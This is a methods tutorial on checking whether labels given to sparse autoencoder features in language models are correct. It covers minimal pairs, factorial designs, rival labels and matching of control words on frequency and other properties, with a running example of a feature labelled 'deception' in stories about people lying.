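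The same method works for a feature, with activation in place of surprisal. The experimenter should write the inequalities before seeing any activations, because someone who keeps adjusting sentences until the feature responds will get a set that confirms the label even if the label is wrong. Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018) publicly preregistered their studies in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*.

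### Listing the rivals

Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, points out that the strength of evidence from minimal pairs depends on the quality of the alternative explanations the researcher considered. For a feature, those alternatives are the rival labels, which the researcher should list before writing any test sentences. Someone who has only "deception" in mind will tend to write scenes where deception usually occurs, and so reintroduce the confounds.

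Researchers can find rival explanations for a feature's activations by rereading the top-activating examples for repeated words, settings and tones, by checking the labels of features that fire on the same passages, or by asking a colleague to read the examples without seeing the label. Each rival explanation should come with a passage for which it and the label predict different activations.

| Rival label | A passage that separates it from "deception" |
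|---|---|
| The word *lied* | Someone lies, but the passage never uses the word |
| False statements | A man gives a friend the wrong train time, believing it is right |
| Contradictions | Two honest witnesses remember a car as different colours |
| Accusations | A player wrongly accuses an honest opponent of cheating |
| Secrecy | A nurse openly declines to discuss a patient |

Crossing deception with all five rivals in one experiment would take 2⁶, or 64, versions of every item. Running a small experiment for each of the most plausible rivals is more practical.

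### A two-by-two experiment on "deception"

Take the rival "the word *lied*". The experimenter needs passages with and without a lie, and with and without the word, in all four combinations. One item might be:

| | With *lied* | Without *lied* |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Mara broke the vase. Tom asked if Mara lied when she said the cat did it. | Mara broke the vase. Tom asked if Mara cried when she said the cat did it. |
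| Honest | The cat broke the vase. Tom asked if Mara lied when she said the cat did it. | The cat broke the vase. Tom asked if Mara cried when she said the cat did it. |

*Lied* and *cried* are both past-tense verbs of one syllable, though the experimenter would still have to check how common each is. Now suppose there are many such items, and the experimenter records the highest activation in each passage and averages it over the items. These invented results show what each label would lead us to expect:

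| Passage | If "deception" is right | If "the word *lied*" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, with *lied* | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Deceptive, without *lied* | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Honest, with *lied* | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Honest, without *lied* | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The top and bottom rows give 4.0 and 0.2 under either label, so comparing only those rows can't distinguish the labels. A detection test with random negatives often amounts to the same comparison. The two middle rows do distinguish the labels, because the labels predict opposite orders for them.

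Averaging over the rows separates the effect of the content from the effect of the word. Write *D* for deceptive, *H* for honest, and add *L* when the passage contains *lied*. Then

$$\text{content effect} = \frac{a_{DL} + a_{D}}{2} - \frac{a_{HL} + a_{H}}{2}$$

which is 3.65 if "deception" is right and 0.25 if the rival is right. The corresponding effect of the word is 0.15 or 3.55.

A two-by-two design also yields an *interaction*, the amount by which one factor changes the effect of the other. Here it is (4.0 − 3.8) − (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.1 if "deception" is right, and (4.0 − 0.4) − (3.7 − 0.2) = 0.1 if the rival is right, so a researcher couldn't tell from the interaction alone which is right. Wilcox and colleagues used an interaction to test whether models connect *what* with the missing object in "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise". A follow-up, *Hierarchical Representation in Neural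 Language Models* (2019), reported two separate differences instead, because readers can't tell from a single number which part of the relationship a model has learned.

A large interaction would suggest a different label. If the means were 4.0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, in the order of the table, the feature would activate strongly only when both a lie and the word are present, so "explicit reports of lying" might fit better. If they were 4.0, 3.8, 3.7 and 0.2, either one would be enough to activate it strongly, as we'd expect from a feature for the topic of dishonesty.

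The experimenter can also score each item separately, counting it as a pass only if both deceptive passages activate the feature more strongly than either honest one. If the four activations were in random order, an item would pass with probability 2! × 2!/4! = 1/6.

The vase item still has a confound, because its honest passages mention the cat twice and its deceptive ones mention Mara twice. Ending half the items with "when she said she did it" can remove it. That ending is honest after "Mara broke the vase" and a false confession after "The cat broke the vase". Every opening and every ending then appears equally often in deceptive and honest passages, so no single word indicates whether a passage is deceptive.

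This doesn't rule out the rival label "contradictions". Every lie in the set conflicts with the opening sentence, so a feature for contradictions would produce the same pattern as a feature for deception. Distinguishing the two labels requires another condition in which someone who was out of the house sincerely blames the wrong culprit.

If the feature doesn't fire when the text describes the lie without the word *lied*, the label may be wrong, or the model may have failed to detect the lie. Asking the model whether Mara told the truth helps distinguish these cases. If its answers are no better than chance, the item is too hard to test the label.

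### How minimal pairs came into language-model research

Early tests of grammar in neural networks took their sentences from corpora. But difficult constructions are rare in corpora, software that looks for them makes more mistakes as sentences get more complex, and natural sentences bring confounds. For these reasons, Marvin and Linzen (2018) built their sentences from templates in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*. A template is a sentence pattern with slots, such as *the* + {*author*, *pilot*} + {*laughs*, *smiles*}, and a program fills the slots with every combination. This gave them about 350,000 pairs.

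The test sentences included all four number combinations of "The farmer near the parents smiles", with the farmer and the parent each singular or plural. A model that always prefers singular verbs would do well on the half with a singular farmer and badly on the other half. If every sentence had used a singular farmer, this preference would have looked like knowledge of grammar.

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, built from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words and phrases. The two sentences in a pair have equal length and differ in at most one vocabulary item, as in "Aaron broke the unicycle" and "Aaron broken the unicycle". This matching matters because models assign lower probabilities to longer sentences and rarer words, regardless of grammar. Warstadt and colleagues also asked people to choose the acceptable sentence in a sample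 of pairs, and the majority choice matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time. Someone testing the label "deception" can likewise ask readers which passages contain a lie.

*Contrast sets* address a different problem, gaps in existing test data. In one well-known dataset for logical inference, the words *sleeping*, *tv* and *cat* almost never appear in examples where one sentence follows from another, so a model can use their presence to rule out that answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small edits to existing test items that would usually change the correct answer. In a film review, for example, "copious" gags became "hilarious", and a film that failed to connect with its audience now connected deeply. Producing roughly 1,000 items took about a person-week. Across ten datasets, models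 did significantly worse on the edited items, by up to 25% in some cases.

The editors worked without seeing any model's answers, so that the edits wouldn't reflect one model's quirks. Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power", meaning that a failure shows a model is wrong about cases near an item, but a pass can't confirm that it is right about all of them. Similarly, a set of pairs can refute the label "deception", but if the label passes, the test has ruled out only the alternatives that the set was built to exclude.

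Well-matched pairs can also all fail to rule out the same rival explanation, because pairs built from one template share its flaws. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, show this for subject–verb agreement in BLiMP. Four of its six agreement sets put the subject right next to the verb, so counts of two-word sequences are enough to pick the correct sentence. In the other two, the subject is always the first noun, so the rule "agree with the first noun" is enough. More sentences from the same templates wouldn't have exposed these shortcuts. They also trained two very simple models on speech addressed to children, one using sequences of five words and the other sequences of five parts of speech. On about a third of BLiMP's sets, at least one of them beat BabyBERTa, a neural model trained on the same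 speech.

### LinguaLens: choosing features with pairs

Researchers can also use minimal pairs to search for features. Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models*, started from a named phenomenon, such as the past tense or simile, and looked for SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B that respond to it. Their method is now called LinguaLens. The study covers 18 phenomena, from speech sounds to politeness, and a later version adds many more, including tag questions and split infinitives.

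For each phenomenon, they wrote a few sentences by hand in English and Chinese and had OpenAI's o1 model generate the rest, for a total of 80 sentences with the phenomenon and 80 controls. The controls, which they call *counterfactual sentences*, are grammatical but lack the phenomenon. They also made a minimal pair for each original sentence by manually removing only the relevant part, even if the result was ungrammatical. Researchers then reviewed all the sentences.

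Their first score, *Feature Representation Confidence* (FRC), measures how well a feature separates the sentences from the controls. Let *p₁* be the share of sentences with the phenomenon on which the feature fires, and *p₀* the share of controls on which it fires. Then

$$PN = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}, \qquad PS = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}, \qquad FRC = \frac{2 \cdot PN \cdot PS}{PN + PS}$$

The probability of necessity (*PN*) is 1 if the feature never fires without the phenomenon, and the probability of sufficiency (*PS*) is 1 if the feature always fires when the phenomenon is present. Seventeen of the 18 chosen features had an FRC above 92%, and eight scored 100%. The metaphor feature scored lowest, at 81.6%.

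These scores are partly a product of the search, because Jing and colleagues picked features that fired on the sentences and rarely on the controls, then calculated FRC on the same sentences. Each layer has over 250,000 features. A feature is unlikely to separate 160 sentences perfectly by chance, but a search this large will find one that tracks any consistent difference between the two lists, intended or not. Scores on new sentences written by someone else would be better evidence.

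How much the scores show therefore depends on the controls, some of which are good. For plural nouns, "The books on the shelf are all about history" is paired with the ungrammatical "The book on the shelf are all about history". A feature that responded to *are* would still activate on the ungrammatical sentence. The counterfactual sentence, "The book on the shelf is all about history", is grammatical, so a feature that merely responded to well-formed sentences would activate on it. The plural feature was almost entirely inactive on both kinds of control, which rules out both alternative explanations.

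The controls for contrast are much weaker. "I wanted to go out, but it was raining" becomes "I wanted to go out, it was raining" in the minimal pair and "I wanted to go out, then I grabbed an umbrella" in the counterfactual, neither of which contains *but*. The feature fired on 87.5% of the original sentences and, by the study's count, on none of the controls. Most readers would still understand a contrast between wanting to go out and the rain, so a feature for contrast should sometimes have fired on the version without *but*. The result fits the label "words such as *but* and *yet*" better than "contrast". The data also have no condition in which *but* appears without contrast, as in "the work was all but finished".

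For phrases with *of*, the counterfactual sentences keep the word but change nearly everything else. For example, "The roof of the house was damaged in the storm" is paired with "She is afraid of spiders", which is half as long and about something different.

Jing and colleagues also ignore activations below a fifth of the maximum when they calculate *PN*. This raises the scores, but one of the examples they give to defend it is useful evidence. The simile feature reached 3.29 at *like* in "Her eyes sparkled like stars in the night sky" and only 0.56 at *like* in "He looks like his father", so its response to the same word was almost six times as strong in the simile. A full set of such sentences would have made a much stronger case than the FRC of 92.2%.

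Their second score, *Feature Intervention Confidence* (FIC), measures how the model's writing changes when researchers set a feature to 0 or to 10. GPT-4o judged whether the phenomenon became less or more prominent, and the score compares the result with changes to random features. Politeness scored highest of the five features tested, at 46.9%. The past tense scored 8.3%. Switching its feature off succeeded in 48% of 50 trials, against 44% for random features, a difference of two trials. For simile, switching off the chosen feature worked less often than switching off random ones. The formula counts half the size of such a backward effect as positive, so a larger effect in the wrong direction would raise the score. Jing and colleagues say all five features show clear causality, which overstates the evidence for the past tense and simile.

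Hardy and Padó (2026) ran a stricter study, *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, and got a much less encouraging result. They used BLiMP pairs to look for features that detect ungrammatical sentences, picking those whose activation was higher on the ungrammatical sentence than on the grammatical one by the largest average margin. If these features detect violations, switching them off should make the ungrammatical sentence more probable, leave the grammatical one nearly unchanged, and affect the ungrammatical one more than the grammatical one. Hardy and Padó required all three effects in the same layer, along with significance tests against random features.

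Ungrammatical sentences became more probable, and the increase was statistically significant for 6 to 13 of the 13 phenomena, depending on the model. But across six models, only one phenomenon, in GPT-2, met all three requirements with statistical significance. Most of the chosen features also affected grammatical sentences. Testing only the first prediction would have made every model appear to contain violation detectors.

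### Where to read the activation

Hardy and Padó averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens in a sentence, and they suggest their selection score may have missed the right features. Averaging dilutes brief responses. A feature that reaches 4.0 at one token of a 16-token sentence and is zero elsewhere averages 0.25, which is lower than the average for a feature that stays near 0.3 throughout.

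Jing and colleagues removed features that fire on almost everything, then compared ways of ranking the remaining candidates for three phenomena. The simile feature ranked 13th by the share of sentences on which it fired at all, but 1,121st by total activation. The politeness feature ranked 6th by the first measure and 111th by the second.

Psycholinguists usually choose one word or region to measure in advance and keep it the same in every condition. *Controlled Evaluation of Grammatical Knowledge in Mandarin Chinese Language Models* (2021) keeps the measured words fixed within each item and varies the earlier text. *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) measures at a later phrase, such as *yesterday*, because it appears in all four versions of the sentence. The final *it* in the vase item could serve the same purpose. Any difference in activation there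 must come from the earlier text, since the token is identical.

A feature for the word *lied* may fire at *lied* but be inactive by the last token, *it*, so reading only the last token would miss the response. Wilcox and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by measuring surprisal both at the next word and over the rest of the clause, since some effects are local and others build up gradually.

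Taking the highest activation in the passage catches a response wherever it occurs, as would a monitor that raises an alarm at any token. But it also gives a feature more chances to fire in longer passages. If a feature fires by accident on 1% of tokens, independently, it will fire at least once in 14% of 15-token passages and 26% of 30-token passages. The maximum alone also doesn't show where the response occurred, so it is sensible to use it for the main comparison and record its position as well. In the deceptive passage with *lied*, both labels predict a maximum of 4.0, but a peak at *lied* supports the word label and a peak at *cat* supports the deception label.

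Equal length should therefore mean equal numbers of tokens. BLiMP measures length in entries from its own vocabulary, where *visit* and *drop by* are one entry each, so some of its pairs differ in their number of words. Even two single words can differ in token count, because a model may split the rarer one into two tokens, which shifts every later token by one position. The experimenter can run every sentence through the model's tokeniser and replace any word that splits into a different number of tokens from its counterpart.

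Many SAEs keep only the *k* strongest features at each token and set the rest to zero. Jing and colleagues used one with *k* = 128 and note that it can lose relevant activations. Changing a word might strengthen other features enough to push the tested one out of the top 128, even if its own value hardly changes. Checking the feature's value before the cutoff shows whether this happened.

### Constructed sentences and natural text

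One objection is that SAEs learn their features from ordinary text, so a feature might not activate on a sentence like "Tom asked if Mara cried when she said the cat did it" because the wording is odd. An experimenter might then reject a good label.

Warstadt and colleagues faced a version of this objection because their templates sometimes produced implausible sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". They replied that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so any difference between them still comes from the grammar. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues doubt that the implausibility always cancels out, because it could interact with the grammatical contrast. They cite evidence that implausibility affects people's judgements even in a choice between two sentences.

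An odd style can hide a real difference in an SAE feature's activation, even when it affects both passages equally, because ReLU sets negative values to 0. Suppose that in natural prose a feature's value before ReLU is 3.8 for a lie and 0.2 for an honest statement. If the odd style lowers both by 4, they become −0.2 and −3.8, and ReLU turns both into 0.

The two-by-two design partly checks whether the constructed style suppresses the feature. If deceptive passages with *lied* average 4.0, close to what the feature reaches on natural text, the style isn't suppressing it, and low values in the other conditions are easier to interpret. If all four conditions are near zero, the experiment provides little evidence about either label.

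Natural sentences have the opposite weakness, since they contain extra clues. Linzen gives the example of "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park", followed by a choice between *barks* and *bark*. A model can choose correctly without parsing the sentence, because dogs bark and parks don't. To remove such clues, Gulordava and colleagues replaced the content words at random, producing phrases like "The ideas rowing in the lamp economy". Their models did worse on these sentences, but not dramatically worse, so they had learned some grammar that didn't depend on meaning. Random words won't work for testing a label like "deception", because deception depends on what the words mean. Marvin and Linzen's compromise is more useful here. Their templates produce simple sentences but keep people and objects separate, which rules out nonsense such as an apple laughing.

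The words used to fill a template also matter. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) found that small sets of hand-chosen verbs give an inaccurate picture of what models can do. Models usually produced correct forms for the verbs they were likely to use but still did poorly at agreement on unlikely verbs. A label could likewise hold for familiar lies, such as one about a broken vase, and fail for unusual ones, such as one about a forged export licence. An experimenter should give both kinds equal weight when testing whether the label holds in general, but when estimating how often a monitor will miss a lie, they should weight each kind by how often it occurs in the conversations to be monitored.

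Perhaps the best answer to the objection is to edit natural passages, as in contrast sets. For example, the feature might fire on a news report about an executive who told investors that a device worked after learning that it had failed its tests. If the experimenter changes *failed* to *passed*, along with any later sentence that depends on it, the executive is telling the truth in the same journalistic prose. A feature for deception should then stop firing, while a feature for corporate scandal or financial vocabulary should keep firing. The experimenter can also make the reverse edit, adding a lie to a passage on which the feature did not fire.

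Editing texts is slower than filling templates and makes it harder to cross several factors at once. But edited and templated texts have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both. If the feature passes on edited news reports but fails on constructed stories whose lies the model could clearly identify, a narrower label such as "deception in news reports" may be accurate, and a monitor for chat conversations would need a different feature.

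## Matching the controls for word frequency and other properties

In the vase item, half the passages contain *lied* and half contain *cried*. If *lied* were ten times as common as *cried*, a feature that responds more strongly to common words would respond more strongly to the passages with *lied*, and the experimenter could mistake this effect of frequency for a response to the word itself. The two frequencies are easy to look up, but it is harder to decide what else to match and how closely.

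### Measuring how common a word is

*Lexical frequency* is how often a word occurs in a body of text. Van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues (2014), in *SUBTLEX-UK*, call it arguably the most important variable in word recognition research. In one standard task, volunteers press a button to indicate whether a string of letters is a real word, and they respond faster to common words. Brysbaert, Mandera and Keuleers, in *The word frequency effect in word processing*, attribute 30–40% of the variation in such tasks to frequency.

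The effect depends on ratios. Going from one occurrence per million words to two speeds people up about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Van Heuven and colleagues therefore proposed a logarithmic measure, the *Zipf scale*:

$$\text{Zipf} = \log_{10}(\text{occurrences per million words}) + 3$$

A word that occurs once per million words, such as *dumpling* or *perpetrator*, has a Zipf value of 3. *Bedroom*, at about 100 per million, has a value of 5, and *the* is around 7. A difference of 1 means one word is ten times as common as the other, and a difference of 0.3 means twice as common.

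In SUBTLEX-UK, which counts 201 million words of British television subtitles, about 80% of the different words occur less than once per million words, and nearly half of the frequency effect lies below that point. This range is easy to overlook with the older measure, occurrences per million, because 1 can look like the bottom of the scale. The Zipf scale is logarithmic, and zero has no logarithm, so van Heuven and colleagues add 1 to every count, which gives an unseen word a Zipf value of about 0.7.

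Word frequencies should be counted in text similar to what the readers have read. Brysbaert and colleagues report that, for undergraduates, counts from subtitles, blogs and social media give better predictions than the 1967 counts that psychologists kept using for decades. For a language model, the counts should come from its training text, where words can rank quite differently by frequency. *Parameter*, for example, is rare on television but common in code and scientific papers. If the developer has not released the training text, a large sample of web pages and code is the nearest substitute.

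The frequency effect may also differ in size between people and language models. Brysbaert and colleagues describe a small neural network whose frequency effect grew early in training and then shrank with more practice. A large language model has seen far more text than any person, so a similar effect might remain mainly for its rarest words. This is only a guess, but it is a reason to be most careful with rare words.

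### Too many properties, too few words

Common words also tend to be short, familiar and learned early in childhood. They often resemble many other words, as *lied* resembles *died*, *tied* and *lies*. Common and rare words can also differ in concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something people can see or touch. Brysbaert and colleagues report that frequency explains only 5–10% of the variation once researchers statistically remove the effects of such properties. Most of the original 30–40% therefore overlaps with other properties, and researchers can't tell from frequency data alone which property is responsible.

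The range of contexts a word appears in may matter too. *Perjury* appears mostly in legal text, while *lied* appears in many kinds of writing. Two words with the same Zipf value can therefore occur in texts about very different topics.

Whenever researchers discover another property that affects their results, they have to match the controls on it too, which leaves fewer words to choose from. Cutler (1981) made this point in *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance* and asked in the subtitle whether anyone would still be able to run psycholinguistic experiments by 1990.

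Computers have made matched words easier to find, but each added control still tends to leave fewer to choose from. LexOPS, a program by Taylor, Beith and Sereno (2020), selects matched words from a dataset of 262,532 strings. Suppose a researcher wants abstract and concrete words, each with either common or rare letter pairs. Matched words must have the same length, differ in frequency by at most 0.2 on the Zipf scale, and be known to at least 90% of people. According to LexOPS's *The Generate Pipeline*, the dataset then yields about 104 words per condition. Much of the loss happens before matching, because only about 37,000 words have concreteness ratings. One set of familiarity ratings covers just 2,311 words, so controlling for familiarity as well could leave almost none.

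Experimenters who choose words by hand can also bias the list without meaning to. Forster showed in 2000 that they have implicit knowledge of how the properties of words affect responses, and can to some extent guess which words will give the result they want (recounted by Balota, Yap and colleagues in *Megastudies*). Someone who has spent an hour reading a feature's top-activating examples is in the same position, and so is a language model that has the examples in its prompt. LexOPS avoids this by choosing at random among the words that meet the stated criteria. Publishing the code and the random seed lets others reproduce the list or draw a new one.

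### Which properties matter to a language model

It may be worth matching test words on the age at which people learn them, even when testing a language model. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) tried to predict 58 properties of words from the internal states of ten models. The properties came from studies of people and included age of acquisition, concreteness and emotional tone. For each property they used a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state. They also fitted the same probe to shuffled ratings, which carry no real information, and subtracted its score. Frequency and similar properties were easiest to recover in earlier layers, and concreteness and emotional tone in later ones.

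Like a linear probe, an SAE's encoder computes a weighted sum of the internal state, so a feature could respond to anything that such a probe can recover, though a particular feature may not. A feature labeled "deception" might be responding to emotional tone, since words for lying are mostly unpleasant. *Cried* is therefore a better control for *lied* than *smiled*, because it is also unpleasant.

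Other properties matter because of how models process text. The evidence about them is uneven:

| Property | Evidence that it affects features | How to hold it equal |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the text | Direct | Put the tested word at the same token position |
| Part of speech | Direct | Replace nouns with nouns, verbs with verbs |
| Topic | Direct | Keep the surrounding text identical |
| Frequency in training-like text | Indirect | Match within a stated tolerance |
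| Number of tokens | Indirect | Run the tokeniser and match exactly |
| Surprisal | Indirect | Match the tested model's own values |
| Sentence length | Plausible, apart from its effect on position | Use equal token counts |
| Register (formal, chatty, legal and so on) | Plausible | Edit within one text |

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether features in Gemma 2 2B that fire on more than 10% of tokens track position in the text. Using 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, they measured how well the internal state along each feature's direction tracked the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the input. Some features tracked one of these distances with a rank correlation above 0.4 in absolute value. Those that tracked position within sentences and paragraphs were mostly in the first ten layers, while those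 that tracked position in the whole text occurred throughout the model. Most labelled features fire far less often, so this doesn't show that a typical feature responds to position.

Many models add a marker as the first token to show where the text begins. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a coffee feature that fires on this marker about as strongly as on text about coffee. An experimenter who takes the highest activation in each passage should exclude the marker, or every passage may appear to activate the feature.

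The accuracy with which SAEs reconstruct the internal state also varies with token position. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), the error of SAEs trained on attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, rose with position and levelled off after about 100 tokens. For SAEs trained on the MLP, the layer's other main component, the error peaked at around the tenth token. Accuracy therefore still changes within a typical test sentence of 15 tokens, which is a good reason to keep the tested word at the same position even if the feature itself doesn't depend on position.

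Sun and colleagues found features that fire on long stretches of text and seem to follow the passage's topic. One pair of features appeared to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained an SAE in which some features carry their activation over from earlier tokens. The most persistent of these responded to words in coherent contexts, while the least persistent responded to local strings, syntax or repeated templates. A feature's response to a word can therefore depend on a topic set several sentences earlier.

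A single earlier word can determine whether a feature activates. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports a feature that did not activate on any of 255,994 tokens when the model read each one by itself. After the word "Despite", 39 of those tokens activated it, with a peak activation of 9.75. Even a perfect match between two words is therefore of little use if different words come before them.

Sun and colleagues also found a group of features whose activations depend on part of speech. A count of how often a feature fires on nouns is misleading by itself, because nouns are common. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* corrects for this by dividing how often features are active on a word class by the frequency of that class. A value of 1 for nouns means that the features fire on them as often as expected from how common nouns are.

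The evidence on frequency is less direct. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for features that respond almost entirely to one word and its variants. About two-thirds of these features belonged to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency, compared with a baseline of 27%. This suggests that a word's frequency affects whether it gets its own feature. Matching a word from that middle range with a very rare one may therefore mean comparing a word that has its own feature with one that doesn't. The result doesn't show that a "deception" feature fires more strongly on common words.

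Splitting a word into several tokens can activate other features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found features that fire on short fragments of words, and most of these features did not reappear when the SAE was retrained from a different random start. If the control word breaks into fragments and the target doesn't, the comparison is partly between fragments and whole words.

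For surprisal, the closest evidence concerns *entropy*, the model's uncertainty about the next token. Sun and colleagues found a pair of features whose combined activation correlated strongly with entropy. Entropy is not the same as surprisal, but high uncertainty before a word usually means high surprisal at the word. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also relates internal activity to surprisal, token frequency and position. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, that activity was much more closely related to position than to surprisal.

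### Matching word by word

The matching procedure can be short, as long as the experimenter finishes it before looking at any activations:

1. List the properties to match and set a tolerance for each, such as the same number of tokens and a frequency within 0.2 Zipf.
2. For each target word, collect every unused word that lacks the property under test and falls within all the tolerances.
3. Remove the candidates that don't make sense in the test sentence.
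4. Choose one of the remaining candidates at random. If none remain, drop the target and record that it was dropped.

A tolerance of 0.2 Zipf lets one word be up to 1.6 times as common as the other. This is quite strict, because the scale spans a factor of a million in frequency.

A feature labelled "abstract ideas" could be tested with eight-letter nouns from the examples in *The Generate Pipeline*, with frequencies from SUBTLEX-UK. On a five-point concreteness scale, the targets score below 2 and the controls above 4.

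| Target | Zipf | Possible control | Zipf | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| subtlety | 2.91 | minstrel | 2.91 | 0.01 |
| subtlety | 2.91 | choirboy | 2.56 | 0.35 |
| dynamics | 3.28 | intruder | 3.29 | 0.01 |
| dynamics | 3.28 | bagpipes | 3.16 | 0.12 |

*Choirboy* fails as a match for *subtlety*, which is more than twice as common. LexOPS still put them in the same matched set because, by default, it compares each word only with one reference word, here *reasoned*, whose frequency score is 2.73. *Subtlety* is 0.18 above the reference and *choirboy* is 0.17 below it, so both are within the tolerance of 0.2 even though they are 0.35 apart. LexOPS also has a setting that compares every word with every other, which is the right choice here.

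*Bagpipes* is probably a better control for *dynamics* than *intruder* is, even though *intruder* is almost exactly as common as *dynamics*. *Dynamics* ends in *s*, so a feature for plural nouns might fire on it, which would look like a response to abstractness if *intruder* were the control. *Bagpipes* would activate the plural feature too, so the difference would disappear. The full sets also pair the adjective *unsafe* with the verb *juggle* and the noun *strand*, but a test of features should avoid mixing parts of speech. *Minstrel* and *choirboy* are rare enough that many tokenisers will split them.

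When several controls match a word equally well, using more than one can help distinguish between competing labels. LexOPS's *Matching Individual Words* lists 18 nouns that match *elephant* in length, are within 0.25 Zipf of it, and are similarly easy to picture. They include *wardrobe* (Zipf 4.10) and *engineer* (4.14). To test the label "animals", an experimenter could put all three words into "The visitors walked past the ___". If the feature fires on *elephant* and *engineer* but not on *wardrobe*, "living beings" is a better label than "animals", which a test with *wardrobe* as the only control would not have shown.

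### Pretesting the sentences

Matching two words doesn't guarantee that the sentences containing them are equally plausible. Taylor and colleagues give the example "The man had never seen such an enormous butterfly before". LexOPS returned *satellite*, *orchestra*, *champagne* and *machinery* as replacements for *butterfly*, but only some of these fit naturally after "enormous". Psycholinguists check this with a *pretest*, in which people who won't take part in the experiment rate how plausible each sentence is, often from 1 to 7.

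*Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2024) tested whether language models could rate the plausibility of sentences. On four sets of sentences, GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at about 0.78 to 0.92 when its prompt contained examples of similar sentences. Each sentence cost about two cents to rate. The ratings were good enough to filter out implausible sentences.

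Language models were much worse at deciding whether two sentences were equally plausible, which matching requires. Amouyal and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this because it correlated best with people on the relevant set. Their best F1 score was 0.55. The model's ratings of single sentences correlated with people's at 0.79, but its estimates of the difference between two sentences correlated at only 0.31. A model can separate sensible sentences from silly ones and still be poor at judging which of "The nurse fetched the patient" and "The nurse fetched the intern" is more plausible.

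Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. The result still shows the need to check whether the *differences* a model finds between sentences agree with those people find. A high correlation over single sentences is weak evidence that they do. When testing features, the tested model's own surprisal for each sentence is a more direct measure, but it doesn't replace human raters for judging whether a passage contains a lie or has an unpleasant tone.

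### Showing that two lists match

Papers in psycholinguistics often report that two lists of words "did not differ in frequency (p > 0.05)". The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the lists were random samples from two populations with the same average. Sassenhagen and Alday explain in *A common misapplication of statistical inference* (2016) why a p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that the lists match.

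Suppose that 20 target words average 4.0 Zipf and 20 control words average 3.7, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each list. The usual test gives

$$t = \frac{4.0 - 3.7}{0.6\sqrt{2/20}} \approx 1.58, \qquad p \approx 0.12$$

The difference isn't significant, yet the target words are typically twice as common as the controls. With 20 words per list, the test would miss a true difference of this size about two times out of three. But with 2,000 words per list, a difference of only 0.04 Zipf, or about 10% in frequency, would give a p-value below 0.05 and make the lists appear badly matched.

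The test is also unsuitable because it is meant for drawing conclusions about all the words the chosen ones might have come from, such as all abstract nouns and all concrete nouns. The experimenter only needs to know about the 40 words in the experiment, and their frequencies are known exactly, so there is nothing to infer. The test also doesn't show whether the remaining difference affected the result.

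Sassenhagen and Alday surveyed articles in the journal *Brain & Language* from 2011 to 2013 and found 86 that reported known properties of their words or participants. In 58 of these (67%), researchers ran significance tests on those properties, and in 47 of the 58 they mistakenly treated a non-significant result as proof of a match.

They recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation of each property in each list, and the standardised difference, which is the gap between the means divided by the standard deviation. In the example, this is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, large enough for any reader to notice. For word-by-word matching, it also makes sense to report the largest difference within any pair, since similar averages can hide a few poorly matched pairs.

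The experimenter should then include the property in the analysis. For a test of "deception" on passages *i*, a simple version is

$$a_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{deceptive}_i + \beta_2\,\text{Zipf}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where *a* is the activation, *deceptive* is 1 or 0, and *ε* is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. *β₁* estimates the effect of deception between passages whose words are equally common. *β₂* shows how much frequency matters to this feature. If it is 0.2, a mismatch of 0.3 Zipf accounts for 0.06 of activation, which is negligible beside the invented content effect of 3.65 in the earlier table. If it is 5, the same mismatch accounts for 1.5 and casts serious doubt on a smaller effect.

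Sassenhagen and Alday advise researchers to match first and adjust afterwards, because adjustment becomes less precise when the lists differ greatly. They also warn against choosing which properties to include after seeing the results, since trying enough combinations can make almost any effect significant.

### Regression on unselected text

If regression can adjust for frequency, researchers may not need to select words at all. In *megastudies* of word recognition, they collect responses to as many words as they can, then use regression to estimate the contribution of every property at once. The English Lexicon Project covers about 40,000 words, whereas Balota and colleagues describe the usual designed experiment as having 10 to 20 per condition.

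Nobody picks the words to suit a hypothesis, which largely removes Forster's problem. Properties such as frequency also keep their full range of values. A designed experiment typically splits them into "high" and "low", which wastes information and can exaggerate or hide a curved relationship.

The main objection was that data on this scale might be too noisy. In 2009 Sibley, Kello and Seidenberg checked four megastudies for the well-known finding that people are slower to read aloud words with irregular spellings, such as *pint* (compare *hint* and *mint*), mainly when the words are rare. The pattern varied across the datasets. Balota and colleagues repeated the check on the English Lexicon Project, adjusting for differences in speed between volunteers, and mostly recovered the published results, although not every comparison was significant.

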